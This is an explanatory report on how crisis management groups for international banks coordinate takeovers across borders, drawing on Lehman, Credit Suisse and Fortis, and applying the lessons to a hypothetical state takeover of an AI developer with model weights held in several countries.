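# Cross-border crisis management groups and foreign recognition of a state takeover of an AI developer

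## Lehman's collapse and the problem of taking over a company in several countries

A government takes over a company under its own law, which binds people and property only within its borders. Other governments and courts decide how much effect the takeover has abroad. Their decisions hardly matter for a company with all its staff and property at home, but they matter a great deal for a group of companies that runs as one business in many countries.

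Regulators have studied this problem most closely in international banks. Since the financial crisis of 2008 they have prepared for bank failures through crisis management groups, each of which brings together in advance the authorities of the countries where a particular bank matters most. Developers of advanced AI raise a similar problem, because a developer may have its parent company in one country, its researchers in a second and its computers in several more. In 2026 American politicians and officials began to discuss whether the state should own part of such firms. The bank rules do not cover AI developers, so any lesson drawn from them about AI is an inference. They are still a sensible place to begin, and the collapse of Lehman Brothers did the most to prompt them.

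### One business, many companies

Lehman was one of the four biggest investment banks in the United States. Its parent company, Lehman Brothers Holdings Inc., filed for bankruptcy in New York on September 15, 2008. Sources differ on how many companies were under the parent. Fleming and Sarkar, in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, give 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010) gives 2,985 legal entities in some 50 countries. The lower figure presumably leaves out many minor entities.

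Lehman's managers ran the firm through business divisions that did not match the companies that legally owned its assets and owed its debts. A trader could make a deal in one company and book it in another, and the holding company managed cash for the whole group. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for bank regulators, said that large international banks commonly had structures just as complicated, to raise returns while satisfying tax and regulatory rules around the world.

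Under this arrangement, the group's London arm did not control its own bank accounts or employ most of its own staff. Lehman Brothers International (Europe), or LBIE, was the group's main trading company in Europe, with more than $450 billion in assets at the end of November 2007. Steven Pearson, an accountant at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), told the High Court in the *Witness Statement of Steven Anthony Pearson* (2008) that payments went in and out of accounts that the New York parent maintained, and that the parent sent LBIE the cash it needed each trading day. Most of LBIE's staff were on long-term loan from another Lehman company, which provided property, computing and legal services to the rest of the group in Britain and Europe.

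On Sunday, September 14, LBIE's directors met their prospective administrators for the first time. (Administration is an English insolvency procedure in which outside professionals run a company for the benefit of its creditors.) Lehman's New York headquarters told the directors at 11 p.m. that no more cash would come. At 7.56 the next morning, a judge put LBIE into administration, with Pearson and three partners in charge. The company had hundreds of billions of dollars on its books and no ready money. According to the Association of Corporate Treasurers (2011), the lead administrator, Tony Lomas, spent the first 48 hours raising $100 million, partly to pay the staff. Shared systems went down immediately, including Lehman Live, which had let the bank and its clients see their positions online. Many clients had also relied on Lehman to keep their books.

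PwC went to court to recover $8 billion that Lehman had moved from London to the central treasury in New York, as Risk.net reported in *PWC sues Lehman Bros over European funds removal*. Japan's regulator had acted sooner, barring Lehman on the day of the bankruptcy from taking the remaining assets out of its Japanese unit. Bank regulators call it ring-fencing when the authority in one country keeps local assets for local claimants or purposes.

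Even inside the United States, no single procedure covered all of Lehman. The holding company filed under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which is for reorganizing a business. Lehman's American broker-dealer, the company that traded securities and held them for customers, could not use Chapter 11 because Congress has barred broker-dealers from using it, as the US Government Accountability Office's *Bankruptcy* (2011) explains. The broker-dealer came instead under the Securities Investor Protection Act, which puts a trustee in charge and gives customers special protection. Separate laws applied to Lehman's insured banks and insurance companies.

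The two regimes also started four days apart. PwC took over LBIE on September 15, but the broker-dealer stayed open for most of that week because the Federal Reserve lent it money, which gave Barclays time to buy much of its business. The broker-dealer's trustee took over on September 19. LBIE and the broker-dealer then filed claims against each other totaling $38 billion, which took years to settle.

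Records and systems went to Barclays along with the business it bought. In an interview with the *Independent*, reported in Leftly's *Untangling Lehman's assets*, Lomas complained that the American estate had given away the information it needed to work out who owed what to whom. Lomas also called it a "masterstroke" that the London team had kept its building, much of its data and several hundred employees. This was not a neutral account, since the London and American teams were quarrelling at the time. Even so, whoever takes over one company in a group like this needs people, records and computer systems that may legally belong to another.

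How much this cost is disputed. Fleming and Sarkar cite the court examiner's finding that the abruptness of the filing may have destroyed as much as $75 billion of value, including $48 billion that other firms owed Lehman on derivatives. They also report the view that the estate lost little on its derivatives, because trading partners had overstated some of their claims and the court later rejected these. Octus' *Lehman Brothers Europe Closes 17-Year Chapter as Court Ends Historic Administration* (2025) records that LBIE paid all its creditors in full, with interest, though this took 17 years. Much of what the London creditors lost in 2008 was therefore access and time, and both matter to anyone who takes over a company to control what it does next week.

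### The 2009 protocol

By the spring of 2009, courts around the world were handling at least 75 separate Lehman proceedings, each with its own administrator, trustee or liquidator. These officials needed one another's records and had claims against one another's estates, but none of them could give the others orders.

Insolvency lawyers already had a tool for this, the cross-border protocol, an agreement on how the officials and courts in parallel cases will share information and divide the work. Zumbro (2010), in *Cross-border Insolvencies and International Protocols*, traces it to the collapse of Robert Maxwell's media group in 1991. The group's parent was British, but two American subsidiaries made up 80 percent of its assets. Courts in London and New York each appointed their own officials, who agreed on who would run the company and which decisions needed American consent. They ended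 with two interdependent plans, one under each country's law. But Maxwell involved two legal systems with much in common. According to Zumbro, nobody before Lehman had tried to coordinate proceedings in more than three legal systems.

Representatives of Lehman companies in the United States, Hong Kong, Singapore, Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Lehman protocol on May 26, 2009. That list comes from the International Bar Association article *Caught in the Corporate Web* (2009). The trustee of the American broker-dealer also signed. The protocol was not binding, and its text called it "a statement of intentions and guidelines". When a New York judge approved it, Lehman's lawyer told the court that anything the signatories agreed on might still need the court's approval. A Reuters report of the hearing, The Royal Gazette's *Lehman strikes protocol agreement for dealing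 with foreign entities*, names Japan, Switzerland and Bermuda among the places whose Lehman companies had not yet signed. InvestmentNews' *Lehman bankruptcy hits stumbling block* lists Japan and Switzerland as signatories, but the lawyer's statement in court is better evidence.

LBIE's absence mattered most because it held around a third of the group's roughly $630 billion in assets, along with documents that other European proceedings needed. In City A.M.'s *PwC in fight with US firms over Lehman*, Lomas objected that the protocol was "unnecessary, insufficiently tailored and unacceptably burdensome" for LBIE and its creditors, and that it would lead other Lehman companies to expect more access than they would get. Lomas also told Leftly that even a non-binding text would place "moral obligations" on its signatories, and that these could conflict with the administrators' duty to their own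 creditors.

Lomas had a fair point. English law made the administrators answerable only to LBIE's creditors, so they should not share a document with New York if doing so would help New York's creditors at the expense of LBIE's. The protocol could not change that, because its signatories had no power to change anyone's legal duties. They could cooperate when it did not harm their own creditors, but the protocol did not resolve the harder cases in which it did.

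Accounts of the bankruptcy often cite at least 75 proceedings and more than eighty jurisdictions, figures that seem to conflict. The count of proceedings comes from people who were running them, and Hughes Hubbard, the American trustee's law firm, later gave almost the same figure, 76, in *Lehman Team Meets with the GAO, Delivers Update on Proceedings*. Fleming and Sarkar write that the insolvency laws of more than eighty jurisdictions applied to Lehman's companies outside the United States, but 75 cases cannot have run under eighty different laws if each ran under one. Liberty Street Economics' *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* (2014), a summary on the New York Fed's blog, more loosely describes the proceedings as having "involved" over eighty jurisdictions. This is probably the right way to read the figure, because a bankrupt company can have branches, securities or creditors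 in places where no court has opened a case. That would also explain why the jurisdictions outnumber the 40 or 50 countries in which Lehman did business.

### Home, host and the reach of a proceeding

Lehman mostly went through ordinary bankruptcy in the courts. Bank regulators use *resolution* to mean a public authority's takeover and reorganization of a failing bank outside ordinary bankruptcy. In 2008 no American agency had such a power over a company like Lehman's parent. Congress created one in 2010. This report also deals with companies that are not banks, so it uses the wider term *takeover action* for any binding step by which a state gains control of a company or its assets.

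A group's *home state* is the state where its parent company is incorporated, and the agency responsible there is the *home authority*. A *host state* is any other state where the group has a subsidiary, a branch, a data center or staff, and the agency responsible there is the *host authority*. A subsidiary is a separate company under local law, while a branch is a foreign office of the same company.

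When a home authority acts on a failing firm, it may need several kinds of help from abroad. *Principles for Cross-border Effectiveness of Resolution Actions* (2015), published by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the body through which the large economies coordinate financial regulation, sets out when this help may be needed. The firm may have a foreign branch or control a foreign subsidiary. It may also have assets or contracts that are located in, or governed by the law of, a country where it has no establishment.

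*Recognition* means that a court or government treats the legal result of a foreign act as valid. *Enforcement* means that it uses its own power to carry the act out. Suppose a US agency takes over a company's shares. An English judge who accepts that the agency now owns them has recognized the American act. If the judge also orders someone to hand over the company's English property, the judge has enforced it. A *supportive measure* is an order that the host authority makes under its own law, without relying on the foreign act, to produce the result the home authority wants.

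The IIF, which represents international banks, and a second trade association said in a joint letter to the FSB that they strongly preferred recognition to supportive measures. They worried that separate orders in separate countries would differ in detail, so that claimants on the same bank would end up with different results. However, a supportive measure has the advantage of letting the host country keep control of what happens on its own soil.

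These terms reflect an old disagreement about how far one country's proceeding should reach. Under *universality*, a single proceeding, normally in the country of the company's head office, governs its assets and branches everywhere. Under *territoriality*, each state applies its own law to whatever is in its territory, usually through its own administrator. The European Union adopted a version of universality for banks in 2001. If a bank from one member state fails, the authorities of the other member states must accept the home state's measures and may not open local proceedings against its branches. American bankruptcy law is also universal in its wording, since it covers the debtor's property "wherever located". But Zumbro points out that a US court may have no power over a foreign creditor who seizes assets abroad. The court then depends on comity, the willingness of foreign judges to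 respect its decisions.

The case for universality is that one official can sell or reorganize the whole business, and creditors in different countries are treated equally. The case for territoriality is partly about accountability, because a host government answers to its own depositors and taxpayers. Some members of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's working group also thought the threat of ring-fencing pushed home authorities to deal with a weak bank early. Others replied that ring-fencing traps money where it is least needed and can cause the rest of the banking group to fail. The working group did not settle the argument, but it judged that real crises had been handled in ways closer to territoriality, largely because there was no agreement on who would bear the losses. It recommended a "middle ground" that assumes some ring-fencing will happen.

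Universality would not have saved Lehman, because both doctrines concern a single company with assets or branches abroad, and LBIE was a subsidiary. Under either doctrine, a subsidiary goes through its own proceeding in its own country. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision states this explicitly and found no framework anywhere for resolving an international group as a whole. The problem in 2008 was therefore more fundamental than uncooperative foreign courts. Lehman's New York headquarters had run LBIE's cash for years, but on the morning of September 15 it had no legal authority over LBIE's administrators.

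### From banks to AI developers

An AI developer's assets differ from a bank's. The most valuable are usually the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which can be copied and run on suitable computers. The developer also has the code and data used in training, chips and data centers (which it may rent), contracts with customers and suppliers, and staff who know how to make it all work. A state might want control of the firm to keep a dangerous model from being released or stolen, to secure the technology for its own armed forces, to get a share of the profits, or to keep an important service running if the firm ran out of money.

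In the United States, much of the attention has gone to the profit motive. In the summer of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to put half of every "systemically important" AI company, from developers to chip makers, into a public fund that would make annual payments to every American. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) describes the bill and reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, brought a proposal to the Trump administration a few weeks later. By then, officials had held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares in the companies or sharing their profits. Wu writes that "Washington has decided that it wants to own a piece" of AI.

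In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects both government equity stakes, which he treats as a "soft" form of nationalization, and outright ownership, the "hard" form. He argues that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches deserved support, which would harm competition and innovation. He would rather address concerns about AI through broad taxes and general regulation.

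A fund like the one Sanders proposes could hold shares in a company for the dividends without having much control over it. If a government does want control and gets it at home, whether that was wise is a separate question from what it has acquired in other countries.

Northmoor is an invented company used here as an example. Its parent, Northmoor Inc., is a Delaware corporation with a research subsidiary in England and a sales company in Ireland. Copies of the weights of its best model are stored in data centers in the United States, Norway and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a local company owns the UAE site.

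Suppose the US government takes control of Northmoor Inc., perhaps by seizing its controlling shares. The United States is the home state. Britain and Ireland are host states because Northmoor has subsidiaries there, and Norway and the UAE are because of the data centers. The English subsidiary is in something like LBIE's position. It is a separate company, and its directors owe their duties to it under English law, whoever owns the parent. In the UAE the group does not own the data center's building, so the US government would be dealing with a landlord who was not part of the takeover.

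Northmoor also differs from Lehman in two ways that make the American government's task harder. First, it may be solvent. Much of the law that helps one country's officials act in another was written for bankruptcies and failing banks, and it may be no help to a government that has taken over a healthy company. Second, Northmoor's weights can be in several countries at once. When Lehman moved $8 billion to New York, London no longer had it, but the US government could hold a copy of the weights in an American data center while the copy in the UAE kept running.

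## How crisis management groups for banks work

A crisis management group, or CMG, brings together a bank's home authority and its most important host authorities while the bank is still healthy. By contrast, the officials who signed the Lehman protocol began to coordinate only after Lehman had failed, when each already owed duties to a different set of creditors.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) designed the model. The board's members are national authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, international financial institutions, and groups of regulators and central bankers. It also consults about 70 other jurisdictions through regional groups (FSB, 2026). Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, chairs it. The FSB's decisions create no legal rights or duties, so its standards have legal force only where countries write them into their own rules.

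The main standard is the FSB's *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024). The FSB adopted it in October 2011, and G20 leaders endorsed it a month later. The wording of its twelve attributes has not changed since, though the FSB has added guidance in annexes. Most of the attributes concern powers an authority needs at home, such as the power to replace a bank's directors or override its shareholders. Attributes 7, 8, 9 and 12 deal with cooperation between countries.

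### What the Key Attributes ask of home and host authorities

Attribute 7 covers national law. Each authority's legal mandate should allow and strongly encourage it to work with foreign authorities. A host authority should have powers over the local branches of foreign banks and be able to use them to help the home authority, for example by ordering the transfer of local property to a temporary company that the home authority has set up. Each country should also have a quick procedure for giving effect to foreign resolution measures, by recognizing them or taking supportive measures of its own, provided the foreign proceeding treats creditors equitably. Its law should not favor creditors of one nationality over those of another.

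Attribute 7 also lets the host authority take its own measures if the home authority does nothing or acts without enough regard for the host country's financial stability. The host authority should first notify and consult the home authority, but it does not need permission. The FSB intends this for exceptional cases, though in practice the host authority decides whether its case is exceptional.

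Under Attribute 8, the home and key host authorities of every financial firm that is systemically important worldwide should maintain a crisis management group (CMG). Its members should include the bank supervisors, central banks, resolution authorities, finance ministries and deposit insurers of each country where the firm has operations that are material to its resolution.

Attribute 9 calls for a written cooperation agreement for each of these firms. The agreement sets out who does what before and during a crisis, how the authorities share information, and how they will inform and consult each other before taking significant steps. Top officials should meet at least once a year to review the strategy. The authorities should disclose that the agreement exists, but they may keep its contents confidential.

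Under the FSB's Attribute 12, countries should remove legal obstacles that stop their authorities from exchanging information. They should also require banks to keep systems that can produce the essential facts quickly, for example within 24 hours, both for each legal entity and for the whole business. Each bank must also keep an inventory of its main information systems and their locations, which would have helped Lehman's administrators in London.

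### One group from planning to crisis

Much of the public information about CMGs' daily work comes from the FSB's *Good Practices for Crisis Management Groups* (2021), which draws on a survey of authorities in twelve jurisdictions. The CMG for Credit Suisse, the Swiss bank that came close to collapse in March 2023, is a good example because the FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) describes the group's work in detail.

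The home authority sets the criteria for membership of a crisis management group and chairs its meetings. For Credit Suisse this was FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator. It worked most closely with the Bank of England and three American agencies: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINMA did not invite the SEC and New York State's financial regulator to join until November 2022, when the bank was already in trouble. The SEC then took some time to join because its commissioners had to agree to the terms of the existing cooperation agreements. The Key Attributes also list finance ministries as members, but in 2021 only some crisis management groups included them, and each home authority generally planned separately for dealing with its own ministry.

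In a typical cooperation agreement, the home authority promises to warn the others without undue delay if the bank gets into difficulty, and to consider how its actions affect other countries. The host authorities promise to report local problems and not to pre-empt the home authority, though they reserve the right to act alone. Most crisis management groups had an agreement by 2021. The Financial Stability Board found that those without one still met and exchanged information, so a signed agreement matters less than it might seem, at least outside a crisis.

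The home authority also leads in writing the resolution plan. The plan for Credit Suisse used a strategy called *single point of entry*, in which one authority uses its powers on the company at the top of the business. The foreign subsidiaries can then stay open without separate proceedings, which Lehman's London arm could not do. FINMA would have used *bail-in*, wiping out the shareholders and turning the bank's bonds into new shares, so that the bondholders recapitalized the bank and became its owners. Global banks have to keep a stock of debt that authorities can convert this way. Some other banks have a *multiple point of entry* plan, under which several authorities each resolve the part of the business in their own region.

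Host authorities do not necessarily see the whole plan. In most CMGs, the home authority has shared the strategy and a high-level version of the plan. A host authority may also keep its own plan for the bank's local operations, and this plan should be as consistent as possible with the main one.

The authorities then assess whether they have the legal powers and practical capacity to carry out the plan, and how it would affect the financial system and the wider economy. If they find an obstacle, they should be able to make the bank change its structure or business practices. The home authority runs the assessment, and the host authorities contribute their own findings. Top officials should review the strategy every year, but the FSB's formal round of assessments takes place every two years. Banks often present their progress at CMG meetings, sometimes with live demonstrations of their systems.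 Some home authorities follow up with a letter listing what the members want fixed.

CMGs meet at least once a year, often for a full day, and many have added video calls since the pandemic. Some also write playbooks, which record the decisions each authority would have to make in a crisis, the information it would need and the people to call. FINMA held a workshop in 2019 on moving spare cash between a bank's companies in different countries. In 2020 it held another, which used an invented crisis to show members what would drive one another's decisions about capital held in subsidiaries. As of 2021, most CMGs had not yet tested their playbooks.

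When a bank runs into trouble, the meetings become more frequent and more specific. FINMA began intensive meetings on Credit Suisse in the summer of 2022. From October it worked with the other members on a timeline for the resolution, showed them its valuations of the bank and took them through drafts of the order that would put the bank into resolution. The drafts were in German, so FINMA supplied English translations to help the foreign authorities prepare to recognize the order.

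### What members may tell one another

Bank supervisors usually have a legal duty to keep what they learn secret. The FSB's guidance therefore calls for *legal gateways*, provisions in national law that let an authority share non-public information with a foreign authority that needs it for resolution work. The information can include the names of customers and trading partners, subject to the country's data protection and bank secrecy rules.

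As a condition of receiving the information, the recipient may use it only for resolution, and only staff who need it for that work should see it. The recipient may not pass it to anyone else, including another authority, without the express consent of the authority that supplied it. If a court or legislature orders disclosure, the recipient should warn the supplier and take reasonable steps to resist. Freedom of information laws should exempt the material altogether.

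An authority should not refuse to share information on grounds of confidentiality if the recipient has adequate protections. For especially sensitive matters, the authorities may limit the exchange to their top officials. They commit only to "best endeavours", however, and an authority whose own law forbids disclosure can only tell the others, look for a way around the restriction and alert its legislature.

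### Host states outside the group

A country's membership of a CMG depends mainly on how important it is to the bank, but a subsidiary that is a minor part of a global business can still be one of the largest banks in a small economy. New Rules for Global Finance, a campaign group, complained that smaller host countries are often excluded and may not be told about plans that affect their financial systems.

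The FSB (2015) accepted that a CMG has to balance including more authorities against working efficiently, and issued guidance on giving authorities outside the group the information they need. Under this guidance, the home authority and a host authority outside the CMG assess together whether the bank is systemically important in the host's country. By 2021, the home authorities of at least five global banks had made arrangements with authorities outside the CMG, including regional meetings, memoranda of understanding and regular calls.

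The Credit Suisse case showed that a bank's crisis can concern even countries with little direct exposure to it. When FINMA ordered a class of the bank's bonds to be written off, authorities in London, Hong Kong and the EU issued statements to reassure investors who held similar bonds in other banks. Asian markets were the first to open after the weekend of the rescue, and FINMA had spoken to regulators in the region beforehand, which helped them give the markets a consistent message. The FSB concluded that home authorities should keep all the main affected countries informed, even where the effect is indirect.

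In January 2026 the FSB added a note to its *Good Practices for Crisis Management Groups* (2026) with observations from the 2023 bank failures on communicating with host authorities that are not CMG members. The FSB's *2025 Resolution Report* (2026), published alongside it, includes the results of a survey on the same question. Respondents found the 2015 guidance mostly adequate, but few host authorities had used the joint assessment it offers. Respondents suggested that home authorities also consider a country's time zone, whether the bank has a branch there, and how a bail-in would affect its markets.

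The survey found that contacts worked best when authorities had set them up before a crisis, because that gave them time to sign confidentiality agreements. Some home authorities let outsiders attend CMG meetings as observers or invite them to a larger, separate forum, but members may speak less candidly when more people are listening. All of this is only guidance, so a host authority outside the CMG depends on the home authority's willingness to communicate with it.

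### How ready the groups are

For the FSB's latest round of assessments, CMGs reviewed 29 global banks and 14 clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets and guarantee their trades. Most countries now have the basic laws in place, and banks have become better at valuing themselves and reporting their cash position quickly. Many authorities have run exercises, some jointly with authorities abroad. Work on clearing houses began later and is less advanced. Nearly half of their CMGs have tested how they would share information and coordinate in a crisis.

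Bail-in across borders remains difficult even for banks, where preparation has gone furthest. A bank may have sold bonds to investors in several countries, each with its own securities laws, and foreign courts or authorities may have to recognize the conversion of those bonds into shares. The FSB has set up a task force on this problem. A bank with fresh capital can also still run out of cash, and home and host authorities have not always agreed on who would cover a shortage of a foreign currency. The FSB considers the remaining gaps to be mostly in carrying out the rules rather than in the rules themselves.

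These findings deserve some caution because the home authorities assess the banks they are responsible for and report the results themselves. The 2020 survey, in which every respondent said that CMGs were achieving their aims, deserves the same caution because the respondents were members of the CMGs.

### Credit Suisse in March 2023

The failure of Credit Suisse was a better test of crisis management groups than any self-assessment. FINMA (2023) blamed the failure on poor execution of the bank's strategy, repeated scandals and management errors, which cost it the confidence of clients and investors. In the first half of October 2022, as much as 12 to 15 billion Swiss francs left the bank each day, but it survived that run without help from the central bank. A second run began on March 15, 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank failed in California. By Sunday, March 19, FINMA judged that Credit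 Suisse was no longer viable because it was running out of cash, even though its capital was still above the legal minimum.

By then the resolution was ready. FINMA had valued the bank in November and again in March, and had cut the time to carry out the plan to five days. On the morning of Saturday, March 18, the CMG's members received near-final documents. Under the plan, FINMA would have converted more than 50 billion francs of debt into shares and appointed new managers. Credit Suisse would have opened on Monday with core capital of about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets, extraordinarily high for a bank, and with access to 100 billion francs from the Swiss central bank.

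According to the FSB, the host authorities involved confirmed that they were ready to support this and confident that it could work, though the same report shows that one of them, the SEC, had reservations. Under American law, turning bonds into shares counts as a sale of securities, so Credit Suisse would have had to register the new shares with the SEC or qualify for an exemption. This applied to all the bonds that American investors held, whatever law governed the bonds. The SEC does not confirm exemptions in advance, so the bank had to rely on the opinion of its American lawyers. FINMA had worked out an approach that it expected to comply, but SEC staff thought that there would have been legal challenges and that a bank would find it hard to prepare the required disclosures over a weekend.

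The Swiss authorities chose a merger instead. They had rejected nationalization early on as worse for taxpayers and less likely to steady the bank. They preferred a takeover by UBS, Switzerland's other global bank, to a bail-in because they thought it would immediately reassure clients and markets. They feared that a bail-in of this size, so soon after the American failures, could set off further trouble in Switzerland and abroad. BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) recounts that Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, was also unwilling to let Switzerland be the first country to try closing a global bank.

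The government used an emergency decree to deny both banks' shareholders a vote on the deal. UBS paid 3 billion francs in its own shares. The government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets after UBS had borne the first 5 billion, and the central bank provided large new loans. FINMA told Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of bonds, which the bonds' terms allowed once the state had given support. These bondholders lost everything while shareholders received something, which reverses the usual order in a bankruptcy or resolution.

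The merger also meant that foreign courts did not have to recognize a Swiss order converting the bank's debt into shares, an advantage that matters for takeovers in other industries. UBS and Credit Suisse merged under a contract, and FINMA wrote off the bonds under terms that investors had accepted when they bought them. The deal was still subject to some foreign law. Some of Credit Suisse's shareholders were American, so UBS had to file a prospectus with the SEC before it could complete the purchase, which took almost three months.

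### The argument over the unused plan

Critics took the rescue as evidence that authorities will not use resolution plans in a panic. It contradicted a central aim of the post-2008 rules, which was to deal with a failing global bank without risking public money. A month later, the Swiss regulator FINMA published a study of the period before the rescue in which Credit Suisse had received full marks for resolution planning, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023). Switzerland's Expert Group on Banking Stability concluded that the state-backed takeover had quickly fixed a precarious situation but had raised questions about whether the regime for "too big to fail" banks was viable.

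The FSB disagreed that the rules had proved unworkable. In its view, the planning had given the Swiss a real alternative, and FINMA said it would have gone ahead with the resolution if the merger talks had not succeeded in time. Some of the preparation also helped with the merger. Officials had drafted a law on emergency public loans for a bank in resolution, and the government adapted it for the merger within days.

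The FSB is hardly a neutral judge of its own standard, and it consulted the authorities involved in the failures while preparing the report. But it published evidence that raised doubts about the Swiss decision. Most of the 13 large investors interviewed for the review had expected a resolution in which bondholders took losses. The FSB also quoted the Swiss expert group's finding that most of the foreign authorities and private institutions the group interviewed thought the risk of a wider financial crisis was considerably less serious than the Swiss central bank and finance ministry did.

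The FSB has the stronger case that the plan was ready, but the critics are right that readiness was not enough. A CMG can prepare documents and give foreign regulators time to study them, but it cannot guarantee that depositors will trust a bank on Monday morning. A minister who doubts that they will may prefer a buyer to an untested plan. UBS is now larger than before, and the FSB warned that a bank of global importance may not find a bigger one to take it over. The Swiss government has since proposed stricter rules, including a wider choice of resolution methods and more legal certainty in using them.

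The Credit Suisse case is weaker evidence about whether foreign authorities would cooperate. They attended the meetings, commented on drafts and said they were ready. But because the resolution never began, none of them had to recognize a Swiss order that hurt investors in its own country, or leave money in a local subsidiary while the parent was failing. Whether they would have done so depends partly on their incentives and partly on their laws.

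### No power to bind a member

The Key Attributes do not authorize a CMG to give its members orders. A resolution plan is guidance, and the FSB states that authorities need not follow it and may choose a different strategy. A cooperation agreement must specify whether it is binding and to what extent. Even a binding agreement would be of limited use to the home authority if it contained the standard clause that lets a host authority act alone to protect its own financial system. The main exception is the European Union's rule on bank branches, which binds member states whether or not a CMG exists.

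The home state is just as free to make its own decision. The Credit Suisse CMG spent months preparing a bail-in, and FINMA told the group's members that a merger was also possible, but the choice was Switzerland's. If the Swiss had chosen the bail-in, the Bank of England and the American agencies would still have had to decide before the markets opened how to respond, each under its own law.

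## Why host governments cooperate or keep local assets

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision concluded from the bank failures of 2008 that national interests usually decide whether host authorities support the home country's plan or keep local assets for their own depositors and creditors. A host can therefore act sensibly from its own point of view even if it ruins a plan that would save money overall. The host authorities in the Credit Suisse case never had to make this choice.

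### A game with one point at stake

Economists analyze this kind of choice as a game, in which each party's result depends on what the others do. For example, a hypothetical banking group is worth 100 if it stays whole and 70 if the authorities split it up. The home and host authorities have a joint plan to keep it whole, but the host could seize the local assets instead.

| | Home gets | Host gets | Total |
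|---|---|---|---|
| Joint plan | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| Host seizes local assets | 34 | 36 | 70 |
| Joint plan, and home pays host 5 | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Without a payment, the host seizes the assets because it gets 36 instead of 35. The host gains 1 and the home state loses 31, so together they lose 30. The home state would be better off paying the host any amount below 31 to prevent the seizure, and the host should accept any amount above 1.

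However, the host has to believe it will be paid, because it gives up its chance to seize the assets before it receives the money. If it sees a one-in-ten chance of receiving the promised 5 points, the promise is worth half a point, and it will still seize the assets. It cooperates once it puts the chance above one in five.

The host government may also worry that it will get less than the plan gives it. Suppose the home authority, once in control, could move the best assets out of the country and leave the host with 10. Even if the host would otherwise be certain of its 40, a one-in-seven chance of this lowers its expected result to about 35.7, and it does better by seizing.

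Governments that deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to keep their promises, since breaking one makes the next agreement harder to get. But *Resolution of international banks*, a review of the economic research, treats a banking crisis as a one-off game because crises are rare and the sums are very large. That may be too strict, since the same governments also deal with each other on matters such as trade and defense. Still, the Basel Committee found that authorities with long histories of close cooperation ring-fenced assets against each other in 2008.

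### Bolton and Oehmke's model

Bolton and Oehmke's *Bank resolution and the structure of global banks* (2019) formally models when national regulators will share a bank's loss-absorbing capital, meaning the shares and bonds that take losses before other creditors do. Under a single point of entry plan, this capital can go to whichever country's operations need it. This is efficient because losses rarely hit every country equally, so the same capital goes further. But a country where the bank is healthy may have to let money go to a country where it is not.

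In the model, each regulator looks after its own country's interests, and no higher authority can force it to make a transfer when the time comes, so cooperation can fail at two stages.

Regulators may never agree to share a cross-border bank's capital if the bank is riskier in one country than in the other. Suppose sharing saves each country 3, but the country with the safer part of the bank expects, on average, to pay out 5 more than it gets back. That country would be 2 worse off, so it would refuse, even though the two countries together would gain 6. If the risks were about equal, both would agree.

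They may also sign a sharing agreement and then back out. After losses occur, the healthy country compares the transfer it owes with what it would lose if the bank broke up. If keeping the bank whole is worth 10 to it, it will pay 8 but not 12. (These numbers, like those in the table, are illustrative.) The agreement is therefore most likely to fail in a severe crisis, when the other country needs it most.

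Bolton and Oehmke conclude that when the transfers would be too large, a multiple point of entry plan is more robust. Under such a plan, each country's operations have their own capital, assigned in advance, so no one has to send money abroad during a crisis. The drawback is that spare capital in one country cannot be used to rescue operations in another. Some host authorities already do something similar in normal times by requiring foreign banks to keep a minimum amount of assets in the country or operate through a separately capitalized subsidiary.

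How closely the bank's parts depend on one another also matters, because it determines how much each country loses in a split. This is equally important for an AI developer.

### Fortis

Fortis was a Belgian-Dutch group with large banks in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and total assets of €974 billion in mid-2008. In 2007, it agreed to pay €24 billion for part of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, then had trouble raising the money. On Friday, September 26, 2008, its board concluded that without some action it would be €30 billion short of cash by Monday.

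The three governments cooperated at first. On Sunday evening they announced that they would invest €11.2 billion, with €4.7 billion from Belgium, €4 billion from the Netherlands and €2.5 billion from Luxembourg. These figures come from the European Commission's *Restructuring aid to Fortis Bank and Fortis Bank Luxembourg* (2008), a decision on whether the rescue broke EU rules on state subsidies. Each government was to invest in the Fortis bank in its own country in return for just under half of it. The joint rescue was therefore already divided by country, and the Dutch never paid their part.

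The announcement did not reassure customers, who withdrew €35.9 billion by the following Friday. Dutch supervisors suspected that Fortis Bank in Belgium could no longer finance its Dutch subsidiary and threatened to put the subsidiary under trusteeship, while the Dutch government negotiated to buy it. According to the New Bagehot Project's *Ad Hoc Capital Injections*, Dutch authorities had failed to find a buyer for the ABN AMRO business. On October 3 the government bought the subsidiary, including that business, for €12.8 billion, and a Dutch insurance company for another €4 billion. Two days later Belgium announced that it was buying the rest of Fortis Bank and selling 75 percent of its stake to the French bank BNP Paribas.

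As a purchase, this was gentler than the seizure in the invented example. The Dutch government also promised up to €34 billion so that the Dutch bank could repay its short-term debts to Fortis Bank, which badly needed cash. Even so, the threat of trusteeship presumably helped the Dutch in the negotiations, so a host can benefit from the power to seize a subsidiary without using it.

The case only partly fits the second of Bolton and Oehmke's failures. The Dutch pulled out of a joint rescue once it looked expensive. But the Basel Committee also found that Dutch and Belgian supervisors judged the bank's situation and its urgency differently, despite years of working together and sharing information. If the two sides have different estimates of what the group is worth whole, they may fail to agree even when a deal would suit both.

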